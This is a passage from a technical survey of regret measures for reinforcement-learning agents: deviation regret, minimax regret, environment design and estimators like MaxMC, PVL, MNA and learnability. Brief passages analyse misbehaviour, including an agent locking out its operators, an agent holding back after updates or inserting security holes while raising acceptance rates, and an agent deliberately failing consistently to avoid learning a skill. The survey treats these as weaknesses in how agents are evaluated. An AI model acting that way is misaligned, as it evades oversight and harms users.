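Here $h_{t-1}$ is the agent's actual history and $G_t$ is its reward over the next $H$ timesteps, with discount factor $\gamma$. In the first expectation, the agent keeps learning but $\phi$ alters every policy it selects. In the second, the agent learns without this alteration. The discounting restarts at each $t$, so a situation late in the agent's life counts as much as an early one.

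An agent is *hindsight rational* relative to a set of deviations if its deviation regret goes to zero or below for every deviation in the set.

### A world with two states

Elelimy and colleagues illustrate how deviation regret differs from policy regret with a two-state world. The agent starts in state 2, where staying earns 2 points per timestep. Staying in state 1 earns 1 point per timestep, and switching states loses 10 points. The discount factor is 1/2 and the horizon is unlimited, so staying forever is worth 4 points in state 2 and 2 points in state 1.

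Suppose the agent switches once, to explore, and then stays in state 1. At the start, the deviation "always stay" would have been worth 4, while the agent's behaviour was worth $-10 + \tfrac12 \times 2 = -9$, a difference of 13. In every later timestep the agent does what the deviation would do, so the difference is zero. Deviation regret is 0.13 after 100 timesteps and 0.013 after 1,000.

Policy regret keeps growing instead. Over 100 timesteps without discounting, an agent that never left state 2 would have earned 200 points, compared with 89 for this one, and the gap widens by a point per timestep. Elelimy and colleagues see little sense in penalising the agent forever for its old mistake, since going back would be worth only $-10 + \tfrac12 \times 4 = -8$.

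Deviation regret does penalise an agent that keeps switching back and forth. Its behaviour is worth −20 in either state, so changing to "always stay" would gain 24 in state 2 and 22 in state 1. Its deviation regret stays near 23 however long it runs.

### Estimating the missing returns

One objection is that nobody observes what the deviation would have earned. Bowling and Elelimy reply that the agent's own log is enough if the agent randomises sufficiently. The method is importance sampling:

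1. Take a stretch of $H$ timesteps from the log and add up its discounted rewards.
2. For each timestep, divide the probability that the deviation would have given to the agent's action by the probability that the agent gave it.
3. Multiply these ratios together, and multiply the stretch's reward by the result.
4. Average over all stretches, and subtract the agent's own average return.

If an agent stays with probability 0.9 in each timestep, it stays for ten timesteps in a row about 35 per cent of the time. To estimate the return of "always stay", the method multiplies the rewards from those stretches by 2.87 and counts the others as zero. (The algorithm printed in the longer version of the paper subtracts in the opposite order from the definition, so its output needs a change of sign.)

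Elelimy and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value over time if the agent gives every action at least a fixed probability $c$ at every timestep. This can take an extremely long time, because the multiplier can be as large as $c^{-H}$, which is ten billion for $c = 0.1$ and a horizon of ten. The condition also raises a safety concern, because an agent that controls a power grid would occasionally have to take every available action, including disastrous ones.

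In their experiment, Elelimy and colleagues used a more practical set of deviations, which were snapshots of the agent's own network from earlier in training. They trained a simulated swimming robot for 50 million timesteps without resets, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In all ten runs the agent improved for a while and then failed, and none was still learning after 20 million timesteps. From various points in each run, they sampled the return of the best snapshot, and once the agent had failed, the snapshot almost always did better. A graph of average reward would also have shown the decline, but this comparison shows that the agent could have recovered from where it was, with a policy its network could represent.

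### Situations of the agent's own making

A second objection is that an agent that had applied the deviation all along would have reached different situations. Bowling and Elelimy leave those situations out to avoid needing a fresh start. They point out that some methods for learning about one policy while following another do the same.

How much deviation regret leaves out depends on the horizon. The rater in the earlier example gives 6 for flattery after a flattering answer but only 2 for candour, and gives 8 for candour after a candid answer. With a horizon of one answer, the flatterer has no deviation regret. With a horizon of four, switching to candour earns $2+8+8+8 = 26$ points, against 24 for more flattery, so the regret is positive. If the rater needs 30 candid answers in a row to recover, the regret is positive only when the horizon exceeds 90 answers.

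Elelimy and colleagues consider the worry that their measure would encourage agents to seek out places where there is nothing to learn. They propose letting the horizon grow over time, but more slowly than $T$. In the two-state world without discounting, an agent in state 1 starts to incur regret once the horizon reaches 13 timesteps, when the better state's rewards make up for the reward lost in going back. But a longer horizon makes the estimation problem exponentially worse, and it helps only if the agent can get back to the better state.

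Suppose an agent's first action takes it through a door that locks behind it, into a room with no reward, when it could have earned 1 point per timestep outside. With a horizon of 100, its loss is 100 at the door and zero afterwards. After a million timesteps, its deviation regret per timestep is 0.0001, while its policy regret per timestep is about 1. A growing horizon doesn't change this, because the loss at the door grows more slowly than $T$, so the average loss per timestep still tends to zero.

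Elelimy and colleagues answer that if no deviation does better, the agent is doing the best it can in its situation. This is reasonable for an agent that entered the room by accident, but much less so for one that chose to enter it, or for one that has permanently locked out its operators and now has zero regret for never consulting them. Training an agent to minimise average deviation regret could even reward such a move, since a single loss followed by zero regret gives a low average. An evaluator can partly guard against this by looking at the largest single losses as well as the average.

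The same choice explains why deviation regret doesn't rank agents. It would judge one agent on rock-paper-scissors and the other on Go. Bowling and Elelimy call this a fair objection and accept that public benchmarks may still have to rely on expected return. Elelimy and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that ranking by return would be no more informative in that world, because a single blind guess would decide the ranking.

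### How the choice of deviations changes the demand

Hindsight rationality comes from work on games with several moves. *Hindsight and Sequential Rationality of Correlated Play* (Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for games with more than two players or with partly shared interests, where an equilibrium strategy guarantees little against arbitrary opponents. The agent plays the same game many times and compares its results with what it would have earned had it modified its play. *The Partially Observable History Process* (Morrill, Greenwald and Bowling, 2021) extended the idea to very general environments but still required the whole process to repeat. Bowling and Elelimy developed a version for a single lifetime.

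An agent's regret can depend heavily on which deviations are considered. In one example game, a player who chooses In twice gets 1 point, and choosing Out at either step ends the game with 0 points. If an agent plans to choose Out both times, changing only one decision gains nothing, so it has no regret against deviations that alter a single decision, but its regret against choosing In both times is 1 per game. Morrill and colleagues argue that policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms that includes PPO, are implicitly tied to single-decision deviations.

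In another game, changing a single decision is a stronger test than switching to a fixed plan. Two partners each choose between two events and get nothing if they choose differently. The agent gets 2 points at its preferred event and 1 at the other, plus an extra point if it first accepted a free seat upgrade for both partners. Suppose the pair always choose the same event, each one half the time, and the agent never takes the upgrade. It averages 1.5 points. No fixed plan does better, because the partner would be at the other event half the time. The agent would average 2.5 if it took the upgrade and otherwise acted as before.

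Morrill and colleagues prove that no type of deviation that is tractable in such games covers all the others. They originally held that one type, which steers towards a chosen decision and otherwise follows the agent's plan, was at least as strong as every fixed plan, but MacQueen found a counterexample in 2022. A player can stop at once for 1 point or continue, after which the opponent openly moves left or right. The player then gets 2 points for answering right and loses 2 for answering left. An agent that always stops, but would answer left if it continued, could earn 2 by continuing and always answering right. A deviation that steers towards a single decision can correct the answer to only one of the opponent's moves, so it averages zero and the agent has no regret for stopping under this measure.

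Larger sets of deviations require more computation. Morrill, D'Orazio and colleagues (2021) note in *Efficient Deviation Types and Learning for Hindsight Rationality in Extensive-Form Games* that with $n$ complete plans, there are $n$ ways to substitute a fixed plan but about $n^2$ ways to replace one particular plan with another. In their tests on benchmark games, algorithms built for stronger deviations usually scored higher. For continual learning, Bowling and Elelimy give the set of all fixed policies as an example but leave the choice open, so an evaluator could pick a weak set and find almost any agent rational.

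### Regret relative to a learning target

Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, keep long-run average reward as the objective but add a limit on computation. To analyse an agent, they choose a *learning target* $\chi$, which is something unknown that the agent might learn about, and a target policy that acts on knowledge of $\chi$. If an agent repeatedly picks one of two coins and earns a point for heads, the target could be the two coins' biases, and the target policy would pick the better coin. Average regret is then

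$$\overline{\text{Regret}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\bar r_{\chi,T} - \bar r_{\pi,T}\bigr],$$

where $\bar r_{\chi,T}$ is the target policy's average reward over $T$ timesteps and $\bar r_{\pi,T}$ is the agent's. The expectation covers the designer's uncertainty about $\chi$.

For prediction tasks, information theory gives a simple bound on this regret. Suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to the correct answer. The best possible predictor with unlimited memory then satisfies

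$$\overline{\text{Regret}}(T) \le \frac{\mathbb{H}(\chi)}{T},$$

where $\mathbb{H}(\chi)$ is the entropy of the target, a measure of how much there is to learn. If the target is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, its entropy is $\ln 1024 \approx 6.9$. The predictor's expected total regret never exceeds 6.9, so after 1,000 predictions its average is below 0.007.

The entropy is usually infinite if $\chi$ is a continuous quantity, such as a coin's exact bias. In that case, Kumar and colleagues use the *rate* $\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)$, the least information about $\chi$ that allows predictions within $\epsilon$ of those based on full knowledge. For any $\epsilon$, the best predictor's average regret is at most the sum of $\mathbb{H}_\epsilon(\chi)/T$ and $\epsilon$, and at least the smaller of the two. In their example of a biased coin, a suitable choice of $\epsilon$ gives an upper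 bound of about 0.004 after 1,000 tosses.

An agent with little memory may never get close to its target. Kumar and colleagues consider a stream of bits in which each bit differs from the previous one with an unknown probability $p$, and the agent earns a point for each correct prediction. Suppose $p$ is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.2. An agent with enough memory learns the value of $p$ and earns 0.9 or 0.8 points per bit, an average of 0.85. An agent that can store only a single bit does best by remembering the latest one and always predicting a change, which earns 0.9 or 0.2, an average of 0.55. Its average regret stays at 0.3 per bit however long it runs, even though it makes the best use of its memory.

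The designer can choose an easier target, but the choice can decide the result. If the target contains no information, regret is zero from the start and therefore uninformative. No agent can compete with a target that contains all future observations. Kumar and colleagues want a target that an agent can learn in reasonable time, act on with little computation and do well with. They concede that continual learning often has no obvious target like this, even one that changes over time.

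### Misbehaviour in deployed learners

Some companies already run agents that keep learning. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Its developers collect users' reactions and update the model in cycles of one and a half to two hours. After training on this feedback, the system made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Behdin and colleagues argue that more deployed agents should learn in this way, and recommend deviation regret as one way to evaluate them.

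Deviation regret could show that such an agent has got worse without good reason. An evaluator can use last month's version as the deviation and compare it with the current one on today's requests. This distinguishes a decline in the agent from an increase in the difficulty of its work, whereas a falling acceptance rate could result from either. The comparison would also detect an agent that began to hold back after an update, but not one that had always been disposed to hold back under certain conditions, because last month's version would do the same.

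Companies can make this comparison without importance sampling. Before the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a matching algorithm that learns from live results, it ran switchback experiments, which alternate between two policies in the real market. Each policy starts with the drivers wherever the other left them, so the result is close to a deviation return over a short horizon. A short trial doesn't reveal slow effects. If a recommendation system has changed its users' tastes over a year, an alternative is tested on users with those changed tastes, and may look worse for that reason alone.

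Regret relative to a learning target could show that an agent is taking longer to learn than the task requires. Suppose assistants have to predict their users' choices, and each user fits one of 1,024 equally likely profiles. If the assistants average a total loss of 50 each, when the best predictor would lose at most 6.9, the need to learn can't explain the difference. The assistants might be holding back or might have too little memory, and regret alone can't distinguish the two. The calculation also needs a correct list of profiles, which is hard to maintain for users who change.

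Both measures depend on the reward. If the reward is acceptance rate, a code assistant that learns to write plausible suggestions with security holes can have zero regret, and continual learning gives it more opportunity to find such suggestions. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to deployments with a reward signal that people can trust, and give acceptance rates, clicks and revenue as examples of reliable feedback. But these are less reliable than the paper suggests, since an agent can raise all three in ways that harm its users.

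Behdin and colleagues also discuss the objection that a fixed policy is safer because developers can test it thoroughly before release. They reply that a fixed policy becomes unsafe as the world changes. This is a fair argument against leaving a system alone for years, but it doesn't make the original tests valid for a continual learner, which no longer follows the policy that developers tested. The researchers therefore recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy that operators can activate if the learner behaves unexpectedly.

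## Minimax regret: training on environments whose best score is unknown

Deviation regret follows one agent through one world. Developers who train agents in simulation can generate as many worlds as they like, and they usually want a single policy that copes with all of them, including the rare ones. Minimax regret is a rule for choosing that policy. It picks the policy whose largest regret over all possible environments is smallest:

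$$\pi_{\text{MMR}} \in \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\theta\in\Theta}\,\bigl[U_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - U_\theta(\pi)\bigr].$$

Here $\Theta$ is the family of levels, $U_\theta(\pi)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ on level $\theta$, and $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level alone. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951 for decisions where nobody knows how likely each possible state of the world is. The rule requires the best possible score on every level. For most training environments nobody knows those scores, so researchers estimate them, and a bad estimate can make training worse than choosing levels at random.

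### The largest regret and the lowest score

A more obvious way to be cautious is to choose the policy whose lowest score is highest. The two rules can disagree sharply:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 10 | 1 | | |
| Policy X | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Policy Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The worst-score rule picks Y, which gives up eight points on level 1 to gain one on level 2. Minimax regret picks X, which is never more than one point below the best possible score.

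The worst-score rule can't distinguish between policies if even one level is impossible. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (Yu et al., 2026) gives the example of a car that starts at high speed in an extreme snowstorm. Every policy crashes, so all policies have the same lowest score, and an agent that trains only on its worst case never learns to drive in good weather. Regret avoids this problem. Since even the best policy crashes in the snowstorm, every policy has zero regret there, and the choice between policies depends on the other levels.

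The result depends on the units, as it does when regret is compared across candidate reward functions. If the rewards in level 2 were twenty times as large, X would have a regret of 20 there and the rule would pick Y.

### How a new policy can reorder the old ones

If the best possible scores are unknown, we can measure regret against the best score that any available policy achieves on each level. Suppose policy A scores 10 and 0 on two levels, and policy B scores 6 and 5. The best achieved scores are 10 and 5. A's maximum regret is 5 and B's is 4, so B is the minimax-regret choice.

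Now somebody discovers policy C, which scores 13 and −1.

| Policy | Scores | Largest regret without C | Largest regret with C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 0 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 6, 5 | 4 | 7 |
| C | 13, −1 | | 6 |

C raises the best score on level 1 to 13, so B's shortfall there grows from 4 to 7. The rule now picks A, even though A and B have not changed and C is not chosen.

Many decision theorists consider this a serious flaw, because they think an option that nobody chooses shouldn't affect the choice among the others. The worst-score rule ranks B above A whatever else is available. A defender of minimax regret can reply that C is relevant, since it shows that a higher score was possible on level 1 than anyone knew.

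When regret is measured against the best known score on each level, any record-breaking run can reverse an earlier ranking of agents. This could not happen if we knew the true optimum on each level, because the comparator would be fixed. An evaluator who reports that one agent has a lower maximum regret than another therefore needs to publish the reference scores as well.

### A game between an agent and a level designer

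Unsupervised environment design, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in 2020, turns the minimax regret rule into a training method. An automatic designer chooses the levels and receives the agent's regret as its reward, while the agent tries to minimize that regret. If the two players reach a Nash equilibrium, the agent's policy has the smallest possible maximum regret.

Policies A and B from the last example, without C, make a small game of this kind. If the agent plays A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9, its expected regret is 20/9, or about 2.2, on both levels, whereas always playing B risks a regret of 4. If the designer shows level 1 with probability 5/9, both policies have an expected regret of 20/9. When the agent and designer both use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing only its own behaviour.

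The designer gets no reward from levels that the agent has mastered or that no policy can solve, so it should concentrate on levels where the agent could do better. Under some conditions, the equilibrium policy also solves every solvable level. Suppose success always scores between 0.8 and 1, failure scores 0, and some policy solves every solvable level. That policy's regret is at most 0.2, while the regret from failing a solvable level is at least 0.8, so a minimax-regret policy can't fail one. The argument doesn't work for the mazes that Mead and colleagues use, where success scores between 0.1 and 1 depending on speed. A very slow success there can have a regret of 0.9, while failing a level whose best score is 0.5 has a regret of only 0.5.

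Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains the designer by reinforcement learning. This is difficult because the designer receives a score only after placing dozens of walls and objects, and its levels tend to become too similar. Most later methods don't train a designer. Prioritised Level Replay generates levels at random, scores them, stores those with the highest scores and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels. Both methods are meant to score each level by the agent's regret on it.

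### Estimates of an unknown optimum

#### A second agent

PAIRED trains a second agent, the antagonist, on the same levels. Its estimate of regret is the antagonist's value minus the agent's:

$$U_\theta(\pi_{\text{ant}}) - U_\theta(\pi).$$

Like any comparison with a known policy, this gives a lower bound on the true regret. The designer gains nothing by building impossible levels, because the antagonist would fail them too.

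The two agents learn from the same levels, so they can easily fail the same solvable ones, which makes the regret estimate zero. Training a second agent and a designer is also slow. In Mead and colleagues' maze experiments, PAIRED took about 23.5 hours per run, compared with just under 7 for Prioritised Level Replay.

#### The best return so far

Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, uses the highest return $R_{\max}$ that the agent has ever achieved on the level:

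$$\text{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\bigl(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\bigr).$$

$V(s_t)$ is the return the agent predicts at step $t$ for the rest of the episode. Many reinforcement learning algorithms, including PPO, learn such predictions anyway.

Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and that the agent reaches it with probability $p$ and correctly predicts $p$. After the first success, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and MaxMC is about $1-p$, which is the true regret. Before that, $R_{\max}$ is 0, so the level appears to have no training value. Mead and colleagues point out that the agent is least likely to get that first success on the hardest levels.

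MaxMC also requires all the reward to come at the end of the episode, because $R_{\max}$ counts reward from the whole episode while $V(s_t)$ counts only the reward still to come. If the reward is partly random, one lucky run can push $R_{\max}$ above the average that any policy could achieve, which makes the regret estimate too high.

#### Positive value loss

Positive value loss, or PVL, measures how often and by how much an episode goes better than the agent predicted:

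$$\text{PVL} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max\Bigl(\sum_{k=t}^{T}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\;0\Bigr),\qquad \delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k).$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the surprise at step $k$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later surprises.

PVL can be much lower than the true regret. Suppose again that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, that the agent reaches it with probability $p$, and that the agent predicts the same value $v$ throughout the episode. With $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ both equal to 1, a success exceeds the prediction by $1-v$, while a failure falls short of it and counts as zero. The average PVL is therefore $p(1-v)$. If the prediction is correct, $v=p$ and the average PVL is $p(1-p)$, whereas the true regret on a solvable level is $1-p$. A level that the agent solves one time in ten has a regret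 of 0.9 but a PVL of only 0.09, the same PVL as a level that it solves nine times in ten.

So PVL would not measure regret even if the agent's predictions were perfect. Mead and colleagues similarly object that difficult levels mostly produce results worse than the agent predicted, which PVL ignores.

#### Errors in predicting the world

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, add a correction for mistakes about how the world works. They split the regret of a single action into three parts, namely the error in the agent's value estimate, the immediate reward it gave up, and the future value it gave up. The last part depends on where each action leads, so an agent that misjudges this may have a large regret that value errors alone don't reveal. Cho and colleagues train a model to predict the next state and estimate regret as

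$$\text{PVL} + \alpha\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T} L(s_t,a_t),$$

where $L$ is the model's prediction error and $\alpha$ sets its weight. TRACED also gives priority to levels after which the agent's estimated regret on other levels fell. On a set of unfamiliar mazes, it solved 22 per cent more than ACCEL after the same number of training updates and took 6 per cent longer.

The correction is an indirect sign of regret. Prediction error is also high on a level with a randomly flickering light, even if the agent already plays the level perfectly.

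#### Maximised negative advantage

Mead and colleagues start from a real lower bound. In a deterministic world, an agent could repeat the first $t$ actions of an episode and then continue with its current policy. The best policy must do at least as well as the best of these combinations, so if the agent's predictions are accurate,

$$\text{Regret} \;\ge\; \max_{0\le t\le T}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k + \gamma^t V(s_t)\Bigr) - V(s_0).$$

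Suppose an agent starts a maze with a predicted return of 0.3. It picks up the key, which raises the prediction to 0.8, then wanders off and runs out of time. Even though the agent didn't solve the maze, we can infer from this episode that its regret is at least 0.5, ignoring discounting, because it could have fetched the key every time.

In practice the predictions are unreliable, so the final measure uses shorter stretches. For a stretch of $n$ steps, it compares the most promising point with the actual outcome:

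$$\hat G_t^{(n)} = \max_{0\le j\le n}\Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{j-1}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{j}V(s_{t+j})\Bigr) - \Bigl(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{k} r_{t+k} + \gamma^{n}V(s_{t+n})\Bigr).$$

Maximised negative advantage, or MNA, is a weighted average of this quantity over different lengths and starting points.

An agent that wrongly expects to get through a solid wall would make an impossible level look valuable. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This removes the impossible levels, but it also removes the hardest solvable ones, as MaxMC does. The lower bound also fails in environments with chance events, because an agent that repeats its actions may not get the same result.

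#### Solver bounds

For some planning problems, optimisation software can calculate the best score. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, use this to test whether language-model agents ask people for the information they need. A missing fact leaves the agent with two possible problems, $\theta$ without the fact and $\theta'$ with it. The value of the fact is the minimax regret over the two,

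$$\Delta = \min_x \max\bigl\{\ell(x;\theta),\,\ell(x;\theta')\bigr\},$$

where $\ell(x;\theta)$ is the fraction by which plan $x$ falls short of the best plan for $\theta$, capped at 1, or exactly 1 if nobody could carry the plan out. In a task about blending sweets, the current price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from 3,250 to 2,800 dollars but leaves the best blend unchanged, so its $\Delta$ is zero. The price of maltose does change the blend, and its $\Delta$ is 0.093. Without knowing that price, even the safest plan might fall 9.3 per cent short. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52 per cent of the facts that mattered, and 32 to 41 per cent of similar facts with no value.

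When a problem is too large to solve exactly, the software can still report the best plan it found and a limit that no plan can beat. If the agent's plan costs 110, the best known plan costs 104, and the software has proved that no plan costs less than 100, then the agent's regret is between 6 and 10. Tang and colleagues had to use such intervals for the two largest of their 43 tasks. The upper end is especially useful because it can prove that regret is small, which comparing the agent with a better-performing policy can never do. But few training environments come with the formal optimisation problem that this method requires.

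### What the estimates measured in practice

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested MaxMC and PVL on a simulated robot that crosses cluttered rooms using laser range readings. They took the best agent trained by Prioritised Level Replay with MaxMC and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1. They ran the agent on these levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was somewhat higher on levels that the agent solved only some of the time, but it was so noisy that many levels it had mastered scored just as high.

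On a solvable level where only success matters, regret is roughly the failure rate, so a score that rises with success falls as regret rises, when it should rise too. Rutherford and colleagues didn't check this by plotting the scores against true regret.

Averaged over training, the agents succeeded in 84 or 85 per cent of attempts on the levels that Prioritised Level Replay had stored, and in 94 to 97 per cent on those that ACCEL had stored. Much of the training was therefore on levels from which the agents had little left to learn.

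Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent's predictions are the cause, because a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't tell how hard the rest of the level will be. The simple formulas above support this. If the agent predicts 0.7 on every level, PVL is $0.3p$, which is highest on levels the agent always solves. MaxMC is then 0.3 on every level the agent has solved, whether it has mastered the level or succeeded only once.

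A further experiment suggests that the problem is the estimates of regret, not regret itself. Rutherford and colleagues removed every unsolvable level, then trained an agent on levels with a high failure rate. On solvable levels, failure rate is close to true regret, and the agent matched their best method both on its own worst levels and on a set of hand-designed ones. Without the filter, failure rate worked badly because unsolvable levels scored highly.

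Mead and colleagues' results show how much the choice of estimate matters. They trained agents on small mazes and tested them on hand-designed ones, with and without a locked door that requires a key. The table gives the share of test mazes solved, averaged over eight runs.

| How the training levels were chosen | Plain mazes | Key mazes |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 76% | 52% |
| Level replay with PVL | 75% | 3% |
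| Level replay with MaxMC | 83% | 29% |
| Level replay with MNA | 92% | 84% |

On the key mazes, PVL and MaxMC did far worse than random selection. Few random levels require the key, and both scores steered training away from those few. However, MaxMC did better than MNA in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, possibly because most of its solvable random levels are already hard.

MNA also makes it easier to train a designer, because it gives a value for each step. Mead and colleagues' designer builds the maze while the agent explores it, filling in only the squares that come into view, so it learns which additions caused trouble. With key mazes of 21 by 21 squares, agents trained this way solved 80 per cent of the test mazes, compared with 43 per cent for level replay with MNA, but training took about four times as long.

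### Learnability

Rutherford and colleagues propose to stop estimating regret and to choose levels by their learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate. A success gives the agent something to learn from, and the failure rate measures how much it could still improve, so the product is a rough measure of expected improvement. It is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. With the default settings, their method works as follows:

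1. Generate 5,000 random levels, run the agent on them and record its success rate on each.
2. Keep the 1,000 levels with the highest $p(1-p)$.
3. Train for 50 updates on an equal mix of these levels and new random ones.
4. Go back to step 1.

The selected levels had an average learnability of 0.22, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 for the levels stored by the older methods. To test robustness, Rutherford and colleagues generated 10,000 solvable levels, ran each agent on them, and then reran it on those where it did worst. For the robot, all methods had similar average success over the full set, but the agent trained on learnable levels did better on its worst levels than the other agents did on theirs.

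The main objection is that learnability is zero on a solvable level that the agent never solves. Measured learnability may also be zero on a level that the agent solves occasionally. With ten attempts per level, an agent that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of recording no success. In Mead and colleagues' tests, agents trained on levels chosen by learnability had a solve rate of 68 per cent on the key mazes, compared with 84 per cent for agents trained using level replay with MNA. In Sokoban, they solved about 2 per cent of the test puzzles, compared with 36 per cent for agents trained using level replay with MaxMC.

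So and colleagues found a similar gap in the training of a hopping robot. A small hole between two platforms requires a difficult recovery move, and neither learnability nor the regret-based methods directed enough practice there. In a deterministic world, one safe run proves that a starting condition is manageable, but an unsafe run doesn't prove that it is unmanageable. Their method therefore learns to recognise conditions that are known to be manageable and deliberately samples others. Partway through training, a third of its samples were at the hole, and the robot eventually learned to cross it. Across their tasks, policies trained this way handled over 50 per cent more of the difficult conditions than those from the best earlier method. However, some of the practice goes to conditions that really are impossible.

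Learnability also requires a clear distinction between success and failure. Where there isn't one, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the reward, but they did not test this.

### Why learning can stall

Even with exact regret, a designer can get stuck choosing levels where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent can't see which maze it is in. It scores 1 for turning towards the goal and −1 for turning away. Its best worst-case strategy is to choose left or right with equal probability, which scores 0 on average. Its regret is then 1 in both mazes, because the best policy for each maze alone always turns towards the goal and scores 1.

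Suppose the family also contains ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal pays 0.9 and failure pays 0, so regret is at most 0.9. A designer that maximises regret will therefore only ever show the two T-mazes. An agent that tosses a coin in the T-mazes has a maximum regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or fails them all, so minimax regret can't distinguish between the two cases.

The problem arises because the comparator has information that the agent can't get. Learnability, which is the agent's success rate multiplied by its failure rate, doesn't solve this. The coin-tossing agent succeeds half the time in the T-mazes, so these mazes get the highest possible learnability score, 0.25.

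Beukman and colleagues refine the rule so that training can continue:

1. Solve the usual game and note which levels the designer uses.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that it could encounter on those levels.
3. Solve the game again on the remaining levels, changing the agent's behaviour only in other situations.
4. Repeat until the designer has used every level.

In the example, the designer uses the T-mazes in the first round and the ordinary mazes in the second. The agent can learn in the ordinary mazes because they look different from the T-mazes. Beukman and colleagues prove that each round preserves the original limit on maximum regret and that the largest regret on the remaining levels never rises.

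The refined policy may still not be the best possible for those levels. If an ordinary maze begins with a junction that looks exactly like a T-maze, the agent has to toss a coin there too, even if turning left would always be right in the ordinary mazes. The designer also can't work through every level in a large family, so a practical version has to stop early. In tests where some regret was unavoidable, the refined method clearly outperformed ordinary regret-based training.

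### Prompts as levels for language models

Ye, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Reinforcement Post-Training Beyond Static Human Prompts*, apply the same idea to language models. In their method, called eva, each prompt is a level. A "creator" writes prompts and a "solver" learns to answer them. Nobody knows the best possible answer to an open-ended prompt, so eva samples several answers from the solver, scores them with a reward model and uses the spread:

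$$\text{info}(x) = \max_i r(x,y_i) - \min_i r(x,y_i).$$

Here $r(x,y_i)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The best answer in the sample stands in for the optimum. Another version subtracts the average score instead of the lowest, which is closer to the definition of regret. If one answer in eight is correct, and correct answers score 1 while incorrect ones score 0, that version gives 7/8, whereas learnability would be only 7/64.

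The creator samples prompts in proportion to this spread and has a language model write variations on them. The solver then trains on the new prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Ye and colleagues tested eva on Gemma-2-9b-it, a small model from Google, using Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Ordinary preference training on 10,000 prompts gave a win rate of 51.6 per cent. A further round on prompts written by eva raised this to 60.1 per cent, about the same as a further round on new, mostly human-written prompts (59.8 per cent). Training on the high-spread prompts themselves, without writing variations of them, gave 55 to 56 per cent, so much of the gain came from the variations.

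The choice of score also mattered. Writing variations on randomly chosen prompts gave 57.5 per cent, and preferring prompts with a *small* spread gave 52.3. Choosing prompts by the variance of their rewards, the extension of learnability that Rutherford and colleagues suggested, gave 54.8. With 500 questions, a difference of two or three points could be chance, so the advantage over random choice is less certain than that over small spreads.

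The estimate can only be as good as the solver's best sample. If all the answers are equally bad, the spread is zero and the prompt looks useless. If the reward model scores the answers erratically, the spread is large even when they are equally good. Ye and colleagues keep the reward model fixed and acknowledge that eva may write prompts unlike any the reward model was trained on. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that a model, its task generator and its evaluator can adapt to one another while performance by independent standards stagnates or falls.

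### Levels on which the agent always fails

Searching for high regret can reveal misbehaviour that an average score hides. Suppose a coding agent works well on 999 of 1,000 repositories but inserts a security hole in the other one. Its average score is excellent, but its regret on that repository is large if the reward penalises security holes. A designer that finds this case will keep producing similar ones until the agent improves. Researchers have also tried using this kind of training to reduce goal misgeneralization, where an agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations.

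The search covers only levels the designer can produce, so it would miss a hole that the agent inserts only outside the simulator. It also depends on the estimate of regret, and most of the estimates share a weakness that an agent could exploit. If an agent always fails on some type of level, its best return stays low, its predictions come to match its results, and the level's learnability is zero. MNA treats the level as unsolvable, and eva measures no spread between the answers. Training then moves on to other levels. An agent could therefore deliberately avoid learning a skill by failing consistently, whereas an agent that failed only half the time would get more practice.

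To detect this, an evaluator needs a comparator that doesn't depend on the agent's own attempts. The level is known to be solvable if an antagonist learns to solve it, a human demonstrates a solution, or a solver finds a plan. The antagonist is less reliable if it started as a copy of the agent, since it may fail on the same levels.

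## Regret from pairwise preferences when no option is best

Every measure so far subtracts one score from another, but often nobody can supply a score. Search companies, for example, find it hard to tell from clicks alone how good a page of results is. They get more reliable evidence by mixing the results of two ranking methods and recording which method's results people choose.

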